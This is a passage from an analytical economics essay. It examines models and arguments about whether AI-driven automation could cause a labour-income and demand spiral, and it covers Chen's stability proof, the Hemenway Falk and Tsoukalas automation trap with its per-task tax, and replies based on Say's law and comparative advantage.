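In Chen's model, three forces move the labour share:

change in labour share = new-task creation − direct replacement by AI − β × margin pressure

Margin pressure is the percentage by which sales fall short of what firms expected, and β measures how strongly firms respond by automating more. This last term is the spiral. Chen distinguishes three regimes:

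- **New tasks win.** People find new work at least as fast as AI replaces them, and the labour share doesn't fall.
- **Stable decline.** The labour share falls, then settles at a lower level.
- **Explosive decline.** AI improves faster than a critical rate, the feedback overwhelms new-task creation, and the labour share heads to zero unless the government intervenes.

The boundary between the second and third regimes rests on a stability proof that contradicts itself. The proof calculates an eigenvalue, a number that is negative if a small disturbance dies out and positive if it grows:

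λ = −(d·f′ − ρ′ + β·c)

Here d is the extent of adoption, f′ is the sensitivity of direct replacement to AI progress, ρ′ is the response of new-task creation and c is the share of extra income that workers spend. By this formula, the economy is stable when d·f′ + β·c is greater than ρ′, so stronger displacement would make it more stable and more responsive new-task creation would make it less stable. But Chen then writes that the economy is stable when d·f′ is "not too large" relative to ρ′ + β·c, which reverses the roles of displacement and new tasks.

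With Chen's parameter values, the eigenvalue at full adoption is about −0.37 no matter how fast AI improves. Under the formula as printed, the explosive regime would therefore never occur.

In the labour-share equation, when the labour share falls, consumption falls, sales fall short of expectations and firms automate more. The feedback term should therefore make the economy less stable, but in the printed eigenvalue it makes the economy more stable. For the decline to level off, something has to counteract it, such as lower wages that make AI less attractive. Faster AI progress increases displacement, but it doesn't automatically strengthen the feedback. Chen's critical rate of AI progress is therefore unproven.

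The critical rate also conflicts with the simulations. With Chen's values, the formula gives about 44 per cent a year without new tasks and slightly more with them, but Chen illustrates the explosive regime with growth of 40 per cent a year. In the "rapid" case, AI improves by 20 per cent a year, less than half the critical rate, yet Chen reports that the labour share collapses towards zero if the government does nothing.

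The feedback term has two further weaknesses. First, in Chen's account of the individual firm, the choice between AI and a worker depends only on which is cheaper, so the extra response to weak sales is an added assumption. Second, margin pressure measures how far sales fall short of what firms expected. It disappears once firms expect lower sales, so the spiral continues only if sales keep turning out worse than expected.

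The remaining argument is that AI could displace workers faster than new work appears, and that weak demand could add to the displacement. Chen's simulations show what happens under chosen assumptions. In the rapid case, consumption falls by 5 to 12 per cent over ten years, compared with 5 per cent in the 2007–2009 recession. Chen also ran the model with 2,000 random combinations of parameters. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but about 14 per cent of runs produced a demand shortfall of more than 30 per cent. That share depends on the parameter ranges Chen chose, so it isn't the probability of a crisis.

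Chen offers some wage data as early support. Across 22 broad occupation groups, pay grew more slowly in the most exposed groups between 2019 and 2023. But their pay growth had also lagged between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI, and the additional slowdown isn't statistically significant.

### The scenario's 2026 dates against the record

Citrini Research dated several events to late 2026. The table compares them with figures on job openings (ABC News, *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October*, 2026), pay and unemployment (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), and financial markets (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

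| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings | Below 5.5 million, reported in October | 7.7 million in October |
| Unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | About 0.9 |
| Unemployment rate | No sharp rise yet | 4.0% in November |
| Pay after inflation | Falling for most of the year | Fell over the year to November |
| Ten-year US government bond yield | Starts to fall from 4.3% towards 3.2% | 5.02% on 4 December |
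| S&P 500 | Near 8,000 in October | 7,297 on 4 December |
| Nasdaq | Above 30,000 in October | 24,187 on 4 December |

The scenario is most wrong about hiring. It has white-collar openings collapsing in late 2026 while construction, healthcare and the trades hold steady. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. The layoff rate was 1 per cent, close to a record low. The savings lag can't explain this, because it delays the fall in spending, not the job cuts that come before it in the loop.

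Government bond yields were also above the scenario's starting point. If investors had expected the collapse in consumption that the scenario describes, they would have bought bonds and pushed yields down. Xinhua reports that traders instead saw a 95 per cent chance of an interest-rate rise in December.

Falling real pay is the closest match to the scenario. Rainey puts hourly pay growth at 3 per cent and inflation at 3.7 per cent. But in the scenario AI causes the weak pay, and the conflict with Iran had raised energy prices in 2026, so the match is little evidence of AI's effect. Low unemployment also fits many explanations. Unemployment fell in November partly because people left the workforce, and employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Over the year, however, ABC News reports average gains of 86,000 jobs a month, up from 9,700 in 2025.

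Sales of AI have been less steady than in the scenario. Xinhua reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its target for the quarter. Customers may have moved to rivals, so one company's figures don't show whether firms were buying less AI overall. But OpenAI's revenue stalled while the economy was growing, before any slump that might have led firms to buy less.

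## Why competing firms might automate more than is good for them

In Citrini Research's spiral, firms cut staff because their sales are falling. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms would automate too much even if sales were healthy and every manager could see the consequences. In their model, first published in March 2026, a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the wages it saves but shares the resulting loss of sales with its competitors.

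### One task, seven firms

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product. At first, people do every task at a wage of w. AI then arrives that can do a task for c, so each task a firm automates saves it

s = w − c

The workers are also customers. They spend a fraction λ of their income on the product, and those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their pay from new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore lowers the sector's sales by

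l = λ(1 − η)w

All the firms charge the same price and produce the same amount, so they share this loss equally. The firm that automated the task loses only l/N.

Automation also becomes harder as it spreads, because firms start with the tasks that suit AI best. Fitting AI to one more task costs k × α, where α is the share of tasks the firm has already automated. The firm stops when the saving on the next task only just covers this cost and its own lost sales, or s = l/N + kα. That gives

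share each firm automates = (s − l/N) / k

If the firms instead picked a common rate to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss of sales:

jointly best share = (s − l) / k

The gap between the two is l(1 − 1/N)/k. It is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of competitors.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1. Each automated task saves the firm 0.7 but costs the sector 0.35 in sales, of which that firm loses only 0.05. Each firm therefore automates 65 per cent of its tasks (0.7 − 0.05), which is 30 percentage points more than the 35 per cent (0.7 − 0.35) that would maximise the firms' combined profit.

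Workers and owners both lose when competing firms automate too much. Workers' income, including what they recover after losing a job, falls to about 55 per cent of its original level, compared with 76 per cent at the joint optimum. Owners' profit per task rises by 0.016 instead of a possible 0.061, so competition costs them about three-quarters of the potential gain, though they still do slightly better than if nobody had automated.

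Firms that foresee the problem would still automate 65 per cent of their tasks, because that is each firm's most profitable choice whatever the others do. Suppose all seven firms agree to stop at 35 per cent and one secretly goes to 65. Its profit per task rises by 0.045, and the other six firms' profits fall by a combined 0.09. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce because firms can't easily observe how much of a rival's work AI does. A partial agreement achieves less. If four of the seven cooperated, those four would automate 50 per cent of their tasks and the other three would stay at 65.

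In a harsher version of the trap, automation leaves owners worse off than if nobody had automated. Suppose integration is free (k = 0) and each displaced worker reduces the sector's sales by 0.81, while AI still saves 0.7. Every firm then automates every task, and profit per task falls by 0.11. But owners lose only while an AI task costs more than 0.19, about a fifth of the wage. If cheaper inference pushes the cost below that, the saving exceeds the lost sales and owners gain from full automation, though their workers still lose their jobs.

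### Cheaper AI and more productive AI

The table changes one assumption at a time in the seven-firm example, using the paper's formulas.

| Change to the example | Firms automate | Joint optimum | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| AI's cost falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| AI produces 10% more per task than a person | 78% | 35% | 43 |
| Three firms compete, not seven | 58% | 35% | 23 |
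| Displaced workers recover 50% of their pay, not 30% | 66% | 45% | 21 |
| The wage falls by 0.005 for each point of automation | 44% | 26% | 18 |
| Owners spend half their profit on the product | 61% | 35% | 26 |

In this model, cheaper AI increases automation and shifts income from workers to owners, but it does not widen the gap between the automation rate firms choose and the rate that would be best for them jointly. Each firm already counts the whole saving from a lower c when it decides, so both rates rise by 20 points. Workers are left with about 41 per cent of their original income, while owners' gain per task rises from 0.016 to 0.106.

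If AI is also easy to integrate, the gap can disappear. With c at 0.1 and k at 0.5, firms automate every task, and so would a cartel of all seven. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that this is not harmless, because the gap closes only when replacing the whole workforce already maximises profit.

Higher output per AI task widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be good for them. A firm whose AI produces more than its staff did can take a larger share of the sector's sales, which gives it an extra reason to automate. Every other firm has the same reason, so they all automate more and their shares end up unchanged. Total spending on the product depends on people's incomes, so the extra output only lowers its price. The 78 per cent figure is based on an assumed original payroll of 1 for each firm and assumed spending of 10 by customers from outside the sector.

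Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure adds up money and so understates the benefit of getting more goods for each dollar. More productive AI could therefore make people better off overall even as it widens the gap.

### What falling pay can fix

When automation leaves more people looking for work, wages should fall, which makes automation less attractive. In the paper's example, the wage falls from 1 to about 0.78. Firms then automate 44 per cent of tasks, although 26 per cent would be best for them as a group. Flexible wages reduce the excess automation but don't eliminate it, because each firm still bears only one-seventh of the sales lost through its own automation.

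Falling pay also raises the number of competitors needed before anyone automates. That threshold is

N* = l / s

because a firm starts automating only when its saving exceeds its own share of the lost sales. At the original wage the threshold is 0.5, so even a monopolist would automate, and a slightly higher threshold makes no difference. For seven firms to stop automating, the wage would have to fall to about 0.32, barely above the 0.30 that AI costs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that the trap would then have closed only because workers had become poor.

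The joint optimum, however, treats the wage as given. Owners acting together would also consider that automation lowers the pay of the staff they keep. Adding that effect to the same example raises the owners' best rate from 26 to about 36 per cent and shrinks the gap from 18 points to 8. Much of the apparent excess automation would then profit owners as a group by lowering wages. Workers would still lose, but owners would have less reason to support a remedy.

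### Why a tax per task works in the model

The remedy Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on other firms:

tax = l(1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30

This doubles the cost of an AI task from 0.3 to 0.6. Each firm then chooses a rate of 0.7 − 0.30 − 0.05, or 35 per cent, which is the joint optimum.

Whether owners gain from the tax depends on who gets the revenue. With no tax, their profit per task is 0.016 higher than without automation. With the tax, it is 0.061 higher if the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, and 0.044 lower if it doesn't. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on displaced workers, through wage insurance or retraining. If automation stayed at 35 per cent and workers spent half of this money on the product, owners would recover half of the tax. Their profit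 per task would then be 0.009 higher than without automation, which is less than they would gain with no tax, but workers would do much better. In this example, the tax therefore benefits both sides only if owners get more than half of the money back.

The government would also need to know l, which depends on how much of their pay displaced workers recover. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even an imprecise tax brings a large gain. That is true if the tax is too low, since a tax of 0.15 would remove three-quarters of the owners' loss. But suppose workers recover 80 per cent of their pay, and the government believes they recover 30 per cent and sets the tax at 0.30. Firms would then automate 39 per cent of tasks when the joint optimum is 60 per cent, and the loss of profit would be about six times as large as with no tax.

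The tax also faces practical obstacles. The tax authority would have to decide what counts as an automated task and find out how many each firm has. The paper suggests mandatory reporting, payroll records and audits of AI purchases. It also warns that a country acting alone might drive automation abroad, and suggests border adjustments like those in carbon policy.

### Basic income, profit taxes and worker shares

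A tax on profits doesn't change how much firms choose to automate. If the government takes a quarter of profit however much they automate, the rate of automation that maximises profit before tax also maximises profit after tax. The tax could still raise money for displaced workers.

A basic income has no direct effect for a similar reason. In the model, it adds the same amount to spending however many workers lose their jobs, so it doesn't affect a firm's choice between automating one more task and keeping a person. It could widen the gap slightly by attracting new firms to the sector. With fourteen firms, the gap would be 32.5 points.

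Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objects in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that this conclusion follows directly from treating basic income as a constant. He argues that a basic income would also raise η, because people with a guaranteed income could afford to retrain, wait for a good job or start a business. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that their result covers only the version of basic income they modelled.

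The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that a basic income would close the gap. Santens gives no estimate of how far η would rise, and people who wait longer for a better job earn less while they wait. If η did rise from 0.3 to 0.5, each layoff would do less damage to sales, so the joint optimum would rise by ten points. Firms would automate only slightly more than before, and the gap would shrink to 21 points. Closing it would require displaced workers to recover all their lost pay. If they moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little.

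Santens also disagrees with the paper about the purpose of a tax, and would use it to fund a dividend while letting automation proceed quickly. The paper proposes the tax mainly to slow automation, although it also describes basic income as a complement to the tax.

Giving workers a share of profits would help in principle, because they would spend some of it on the product. But a 20 per cent share narrows the gap by only half a point in the seven-firm example. To close it, workers would have to receive twice the firms' entire profit.

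### Where the lost spending goes

The results depend heavily on λ, the fraction of income that workers spend on their own sector's product. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.05 would shrink the gap from 30 points to 3. A value of 0.5 is very high for a single industry and makes sense only if the "sector" covers a large part of what households buy, such as all mass-market goods and services. But the broader the sector, the less plausible the basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their profits in it.

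In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht objects to Citrini Research's scenario on similar grounds, arguing that owners consume or invest the income that workers lose.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply with an extension in which owners buy the product. If owners spend half their profit on it, the same fraction as workers spend of their pay, the gap falls only from 30 points to 26, because integration costs take up most of the saving on the last few tasks, leaving little for the owners. Without those costs, owners' spending at this rate would fully replace the workers' lost purchases. If the lost sales per task exceed the saving, owners couldn't make up the difference even by spending all their profit on the product.

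But the money firms spend on AI and its integration is income for AI suppliers and consultants, who in the extension still buy nothing from the sector. If they too spent half of it on the product, automation would not reduce the sector's sales. The trap therefore requires both lower spending by owners and that the people paid for AI and its installation spend a smaller share of that money in the sector than the displaced workers did.

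Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give two reasons why the spending might not return. First, rich owners may already have all the mass-market goods they want and buy luxuries instead, and firms that make ordinary goods can't quickly switch to making luxuries. Second, owners may save more, and lower interest rates may not offset this because rates are already near zero or because workers with a permanent loss of income can't borrow. Fornaro and Wolf base an economy-wide argument on the problem with interest rates. US rates were well above zero in December 2026, so the near-zero limit did not apply there then.

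Automation can help or harm the economy as a whole. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models automation along with workers' skills, precautionary saving and the ownership of AI profits. In an adverse scenario, automation lowers the income and consumption of low-skilled workers and leaves the economy with less capital. In a productivity-led scenario, output, consumption and capital all rise. Bayraktar also finds that positive effects on demand offset most of the loss from exposed workers, while concentrated share ownership limits how much AI profits add to consumption.

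Another weakness of the basic model is that firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so they never hire people to meet the extra demand that lower costs might create. The elasticity of demand, which largely decided the outcome for market reports, therefore doesn't affect the model's result.

Because output is fixed, falling sales also appear entirely as a lower price. If outsiders spend 10 and each firm's original payroll is 1, automating 65 per cent of tasks cuts total spending from 13.5 to 11.9 and the price by 12 per cent. That falls far short of compensating workers for losing 45 per cent of their income. But outside customers get 13 per cent more for the same money, a gain the paper leaves out. Part of what owners lose goes to customers, so losses for both workers and owners don't prove that the economy as a whole loses.

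Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their simplifications, including modeling only one sector, make the problem look smaller than it is, because layoffs in one sector also reduce sales in others. But owners and AI suppliers also spend and invest in other sectors, which increases sales there.

They propose looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, a combination that would be hard to explain if automation were simply cutting costs. The pattern should be clearest in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI. They suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms, but accept that AI had not yet displaced enough workers for a clear test.

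### When each firm's choice depends on the others

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm automates to the same extent whatever its rivals do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a local service economy in which a firm automates because others have, and would keep its staff if others kept theirs. The title refers to the "big push" theory of development, in which factories become profitable once enough others open, because the wages they pay create customers for one another.

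Each firm uses AI either to support a full team or to replace part of it. A full team earns more from each customer because people can tailor the work, check it and take responsibility for it. But the firm has to pay its staff even when business is slow, whereas it buys AI as orders arrive. A full team is therefore the better choice only when the market is large. The size of the market depends in turn on how many local people have jobs.

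With wages fixed, a firm gains from keeping its full team when

κ × market size > payroll saved by automating

where κ is the extra margin the team earns on the market. Banerjee and Wang set the market at 2.61 times payroll, the ratio of receipts to payroll in US professional services in 2022, and κ at 0.15. In their example of highly autonomous AI, automation replaces 37.5 per cent of the team, which saves 0.375 of the payroll.

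If every other firm keeps its team, the extra margin is 0.15 × 2.61, or about 0.39, which exceeds the 0.375 saving, so the firm keeps its team too. If every other firm automates, lost local spending shrinks the market to about 2.38. The extra margin then falls to about 0.36, less than the saving, so the firm automates. Either outcome sustains itself once established, and the tipping point is at about 52 per cent of firms keeping full teams.

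The outcome can depend as much on what firms expect each other to do as on how many have full teams at the start. Suppose firms get a chance to reorganise once every five years on average, discount future profits at 5 per cent a year (both figures are invented) and pay nothing to switch. If between 13 and 93 per cent of firms start with full teams, the economy can end up at either outcome, depending on firms' expectations. Switching costs narrow this range.

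Better AI can start the move towards automation. If it works well enough without supervision, it reduces the extra margin a team earns and raises the tipping point. Firms may then keep automating in response to one another even after AI stops improving. Cheaper inference has the same effect if it lowers costs more for automated firms than for firms with full teams.

This kind of self-fulfilling automation can occur only under narrow conditions. In the fixed-wage example, both outcomes are possible only if κ lies between about 0.144 and 0.158. Every firm automates if κ is lower, and none does if it is higher. When κ is 0.15, both outcomes are possible only if AI replaces between 36 and 39 per cent of the team. Banerjee and Wang chose the values of κ as illustrations rather than estimating them, so there is little reason to expect a real economy to fall within these ranges.

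Flexible wages further narrow the range of job replacement that allows both outcomes. Lower pay makes a team cheaper to keep, but it also reduces what workers spend locally. When wages fall by 0.15 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in local employment, the range shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to 1.2. Above a wage response of about 0.17 per cent, the conditions behind the paper's main result no longer hold across the whole range.

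If an economy got stuck in the automated state, temporary help might be enough to get it out. In the same example, a subsidy slightly above 1.8 per cent of a full team's payroll would persuade firms to start rebuilding their teams, and the government could withdraw it once 52 per cent of firms had done so. The subsidy would have to last longer if firms still expected the others to automate. By contrast, the tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose has to stay in place for as long as displaced workers recover less than their full pay.

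Banerjee and Wang find that whenever both outcomes are possible, the one with full teams is better for the local economy. They count payments to a distant AI supplier as money lost to the area, so including the supplier's profits could make automation look better.

The mechanism weakens if displaced workers quickly find other jobs nearby, because they keep spending there. Those who move away for work take their spending with them. If displaced workers quickly replaced all their lost earnings locally, automation would no longer shrink the market. In the fixed-wage example, replacing more than about 52 per cent is enough to prevent the automated state from sustaining itself.

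## The argument that markets would absorb the shock

The layoff spiral and the automation trap both require that workers lose pay and nobody else spends enough to make up for it. Many economists reply that the money a firm saves on wages always belongs to somebody, who will spend it, invest it or lend it to someone who does. If they are right, AI could ruin the market for analysts without reducing total spending.

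### Say's law

In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff traces the idea to the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say's *Treatise on Political Economy* (1803). Say's law holds that producing goods generates the income to buy them. In *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, Cingari (2026) quotes a modern version from Gerard MacDonell, the founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, who says that income from production "must accrue to someone" and that this person is likely to spend it.

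The economist Tyler Cowen applies the law to very advanced AI in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* AI companies can earn billions only if customers pay them, so Cowen infers that abundant AI output and huge AI revenues together must mean prices low enough for most people to afford a great deal. But those customers could be other firms and a rich minority.

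Economists already disputed the law in the early nineteenth century, when grain prices were falling, industrial output was surging and many people had no work. Thomas Malthus thought an economy could suffer a "general glut", with too much of everything at once, while David Ricardo thought that impossible.

### What the accounting does and doesn't rule out

Frank Flight makes a similar argument for Citadel Securities (2026), using national accounts. The firm trades in the markets that Citrini Research's essay unsettled, so its reply is the view of an interested party. Flight starts from an identity:

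output = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

Measured output equals total spending by definition, so if output rises, at least one component of spending must rise too. Read literally, "Ghost GDP" would require output to boom while total spending collapses, which is impossible.

But a slump can occur without unsold output piling up in the statistics. Firms that can't sell their goods produce less, and the identity still holds at the lower level of output. The table shows this for an invented economy without government or foreign trade. Workers spend 90 per cent of their income and owners spend 40 per cent. AI cuts the workers' share of income from 60 to 50 per cent, while prices and interest rates stay fixed.

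| Case | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income | Consumption | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| With AI, investment unchanged | 85.7 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 55.7 | 30 |
| With AI, investment rises to 35 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| AI also raises capacity to 110 | 110 | 55 | 55 | 71.5 | 38.5 |

Output falls by 14 per cent in the second row, even though every dollar of output is somebody's income in all four. At the old level of output, owners would save more than firms want to invest, so firms cut production until saving matches investment. Investment has to rise by 28 per cent to use the extra capacity in the last row.

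The economics writer Noah Smith complains in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that Citrini Research has no explicit model, so nobody can tell which assumption causes the crash. In this table, the crash happens because investment fails to rise.

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by the University of Chicago economist Imas, describes an extreme case in which most people can't afford what firms produce, and those who can already have all they want. Firms then cut production and investment, so the economy shrinks even though it could produce more than ever. Fortune (2026) reports that Imas takes this possibility seriously but thinks negative growth is unlikely.

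Flight disputes the idea that people will have enough by citing Keynes's failed 1930 forecast that rising productivity would bring a fifteen-hour working week by the early twenty-first century. Productivity rose, but people used most of the gain to consume more and only a little to work less. This is good evidence that ordinary households don't run out of wants, but weaker evidence about a small group of very rich owners, who may already save most of any extra income.

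### Why optimists expect the gap to close

Say's law can still hold in the long run if something brings saving and investment back into balance. Interest rates can fall until firms borrow more. AI can create enough profitable projects to absorb the savings. Or prices can fall until the money people spend buys everything the economy can make.

A liquidity trap is a slump in which interest rates are about zero and people would still rather hold money than spend or invest it. Cowen argues that a trap requires "a pretty miserable environment for investment and also consumption", whereas he expects plentiful investment because rapid progress in AI creates many things worth building and buying. MacDonell adds that in early 2026 the US economy was short of supply, not demand, and that the Federal Reserve had room to cut interest rates. Rates were still well above zero in December 2026.

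Today's investment prospects are an imperfect guide because they depend partly on future sales. A company builds a data centre to serve business clients, and some of those clients sell to the office workers whose pay is at risk. Better AI can make each project more productive while shrinking the market for what it produces. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, technical progress doesn't guarantee enough spending, because AI can cause a slump by moving income away from workers and weakening demand.

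Cowen also appeals to the Pigou effect, in which falling prices encourage people to spend because the money they already have buys more. If prices drop by 10 per cent, $20,000 in the bank buys what about $22,200 bought before. Cowen expects new products to be attractive enough that people won't wait for prices to fall further. For example, someone who has lost their job for good and lives off a vegetable garden might still buy improved seeds.

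That works for people with savings, but a person without any has nothing that falling prices can make more valuable.

Rising share prices can also support spending. In a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, Bivens judged that the stock market's wealth effect was supporting American spending more than AI investment was, but that it was even more fragile. Optimists therefore can't rely on this wealth, since a collapse in AI shares could remove it just as workers were losing income.

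### What customers do with the savings

Citrini Research describes what happens to estate agents when their commissions collapse. In *Good Things Are Good*, Barro considers two married nurses who keep their jobs and pay less to buy a home. Their real income rises, so they can spend more on other things.

Krugman argues in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that people in the industries AI disrupts will cut their spending, but that lower prices raise the real incomes of everyone else. Albrecht calls prices the "natural brake" that Citrini Research said was missing. For example, when ServiceNow loses revenue, its customers' costs fall.

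Cheap inference strengthens this argument if AI suppliers compete. If one supplier charges $20,000 for work an analyst did for $80,000, a rival has good reason to offer it for $5,000. Suppliers then keep less of the gain, and if the agencies that buy AI also compete, much of the rest reaches their clients as lower prices. Clients who are ordinary households will probably spend more of that gain than the owners of an AI company would.

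Krugman allows one exception. AI could cause a recession if the people and firms that lose from it have large debts, because they might have to cut spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence of that in February 2026. Citrini Research tries to describe such an economy in the second half of its scenario, with failing software loans and strained mortgages, so the two sides differ partly over how much debt the losers have.

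Debt can leave a household worse off even when its real wage rises. In an invented example, a couple earn $6,000 a month and pay $2,000 on their mortgage. Their pay then falls by 15 per cent, to $5,100, while prices fall by 20 per cent, so their real wage rises by about 6 per cent. But the mortgage payment hasn't changed, so they have $3,100 left for everything else, which buys what $3,875 used to. Before the change they had $4,000 left. They are slightly worse off, and with a larger mortgage they would lose more.

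Krugman can't think of a case in which technology caused a crisis by disrupting an industry. The technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended, and streaming wiped out video rental shops without harming the wider economy. But those shops employed a tiny share of the workforce, so their closure is a poor guide to a shock that hits a large part of office work.

### Citadel's five conditions

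Flight concludes that AI could cause a lasting slump in demand only if five things happened together:

1. Firms start adopting AI much faster.
2. AI replaces almost all human labour.
3. Governments don't respond with fiscal policy.
4. New investment absorbs hardly any of the extra profits.
5. The supply of compute grows without constraint.

Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *More on the economics of AGI* approvingly quotes the list of five conditions for a slump. If a slump really needs all five, it is very unlikely. Flight expects democratic governments to act well before AI has replaced nearly everyone, and argues that rising demand would make compute too expensive for AI to do some of the work.

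But the list is too strict. In the table above, output falls by 14 per cent after the workers' share drops by only ten percentage points, because investment doesn't rise and there is no government to step in. That fall doesn't require AI to replace nearly everyone or compute to be abundant. Elsewhere in the same piece, Citadel Securities gives a looser and more convincing test, under which a sustained contraction requires labour income to fall without a compensating rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand.

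The conditions also affect one another. Companies that expect weak sales invest less, so a fall in labour income can make the fourth condition more likely. The list covers only sustained slumps. A two-year recession that ended when a government acted would not meet Flight's test, but many people would still lose their homes.

### Why people might keep paid work

Healthy total spending would do little to help people whom nobody wanted to hire. But Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted in 2026, that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything.

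The argument rests on comparative advantage, which means giving up less other work than someone else would to do the same task. In Smith's example, a given amount of compute can provide a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000 or do electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Although AI is five times better at medicine, the economy gets $2,200 of value if AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, compared with $1,000 if AI sees the patient.

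The example works because compute is scarce. If there were enough compute for every engineering project and every patient, AI could do both jobs. Smith argues that compute will always be limited, and that people don't need any to do their own work.

Comparative advantage doesn't determine what the doctor earns, though. If a fifth of the compute is enough to match the human appointment, the doctor can't charge more than that fifth costs, or more than the $200 the appointment is worth.

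| Value of all the compute in other work | Cost of matching the human doctor | Most the doctor can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |

The doctor may have patients in every row, but in the last row an hour's work pays $10. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise objects that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

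Smith replies that more compute makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI. The value of compute in its best use would then keep rising "without limit", and the doctor would stay in the top row. This requires valuable new uses to appear faster than new compute. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, when scarce compute sets the pace of automation, the value of one more unit falls during the transition and then settles at a constant above zero.

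Restrepo also corrects the common belief that Ricardo's theory of trade, which introduced comparative advantage, requires both countries to specialise completely. In the theory, a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price. Similarly, a large AI sector would both do engineering and see patients, and human doctors working alongside it would earn the value of the compute their time saved.

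Even the guarantee of some work has exceptions. The blog Second Thoughts points to the lower quality of human work and the overhead of dealing with people. If booking, insuring and checking a $10 appointment costs $12, nobody will hire the doctor at any wage. A reader replied that AI would be too expensive for such jobs because it would be in use for research into fusion or disease. That is a good answer for the case in the top row of the table, but not for the one in the bottom row.

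Smith says only that plentiful, well-paid work is possible, a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests. That outcome depends on a constraint that applies to AI and not to people. Energy and land don't qualify, because people need them too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but the land and human effort that went into keeping them became more valuable in other uses. Smith therefore favours some limits on the land and energy that data centres can use.

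Albrecht accepts that wages for some tasks may fall, and describes lower pay as the adjustment that keeps people competitive. Albrecht therefore concedes much of the worry about white-collar pay.

### AI that can do the new jobs too

Optimists also point to history. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation. Albrecht points out that the number of bank tellers rose after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and tellers moved into sales and customer service.

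Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) that this pattern depends on machines being unable to do the new jobs. He considers AI that can found companies, learn new skills and operate robots as well as an ambitious adult can. Two familiar principles then give opposite predictions about its price:

- **There is no fixed amount of work.** When the population grows, people find new things to do, and labour keeps its value. If the same is true of AI workers, their price stays high and people can still earn a good living beside them.
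- **Manufactured goods get cheaper as production grows.** If AI workers are chips, electricity and robots, factories will make more of them until their price is low. Byrnes guesses that running one could cost well under $0.10 an hour, and people would have to compete with that.

The outcome depends on whether the amount of valuable work grows faster than the supply of AI to do it. Optimists who cite the first principle assume that new jobs will appear faster than the chips and robots to fill them, and Byrnes says they need to argue for that assumption. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he adds that the market for such AI would have no equilibrium, because any increase in supply or demand would increase the other.

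An economist can answer that prices can balance supply and demand every day, even in a market that keeps growing. Shortages of chips or power could also slow that growth for years. These replies weaken the claim about equilibrium, but they don't show that people would get the new jobs before AI does.

A reader of the first essay offers a better defence, that wages could collapse relative to the size of the economy while people still live well, because the prices of manufactured goods fall even faster. If pay halves and prices fall by three-quarters, each hour of work buys twice as much. Another reader notes that the outcome can differ between markets, so pay for writing reports might collapse while pay for hands-on care holds up.

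Byrnes largely accepts that people could do well in such a world, provided some of them own capital and the law protects them. But if the only work left is serving other people, wages only move money between humans, who also have to buy goods from AI firms. They would gradually run out of money unless they received some of the profits or government support.

His objection threatens the optimists' case on wages much more than their case on total spending, because he expects explosive growth, perhaps far above 100 per cent a year, rather than a slump. Cowen says Say's law would keep the economy going whether or not people like the resulting distribution of income. Both could be right if output soars and office workers can no longer earn a living from their work.

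## The argument that central banks and governments decide the outcome

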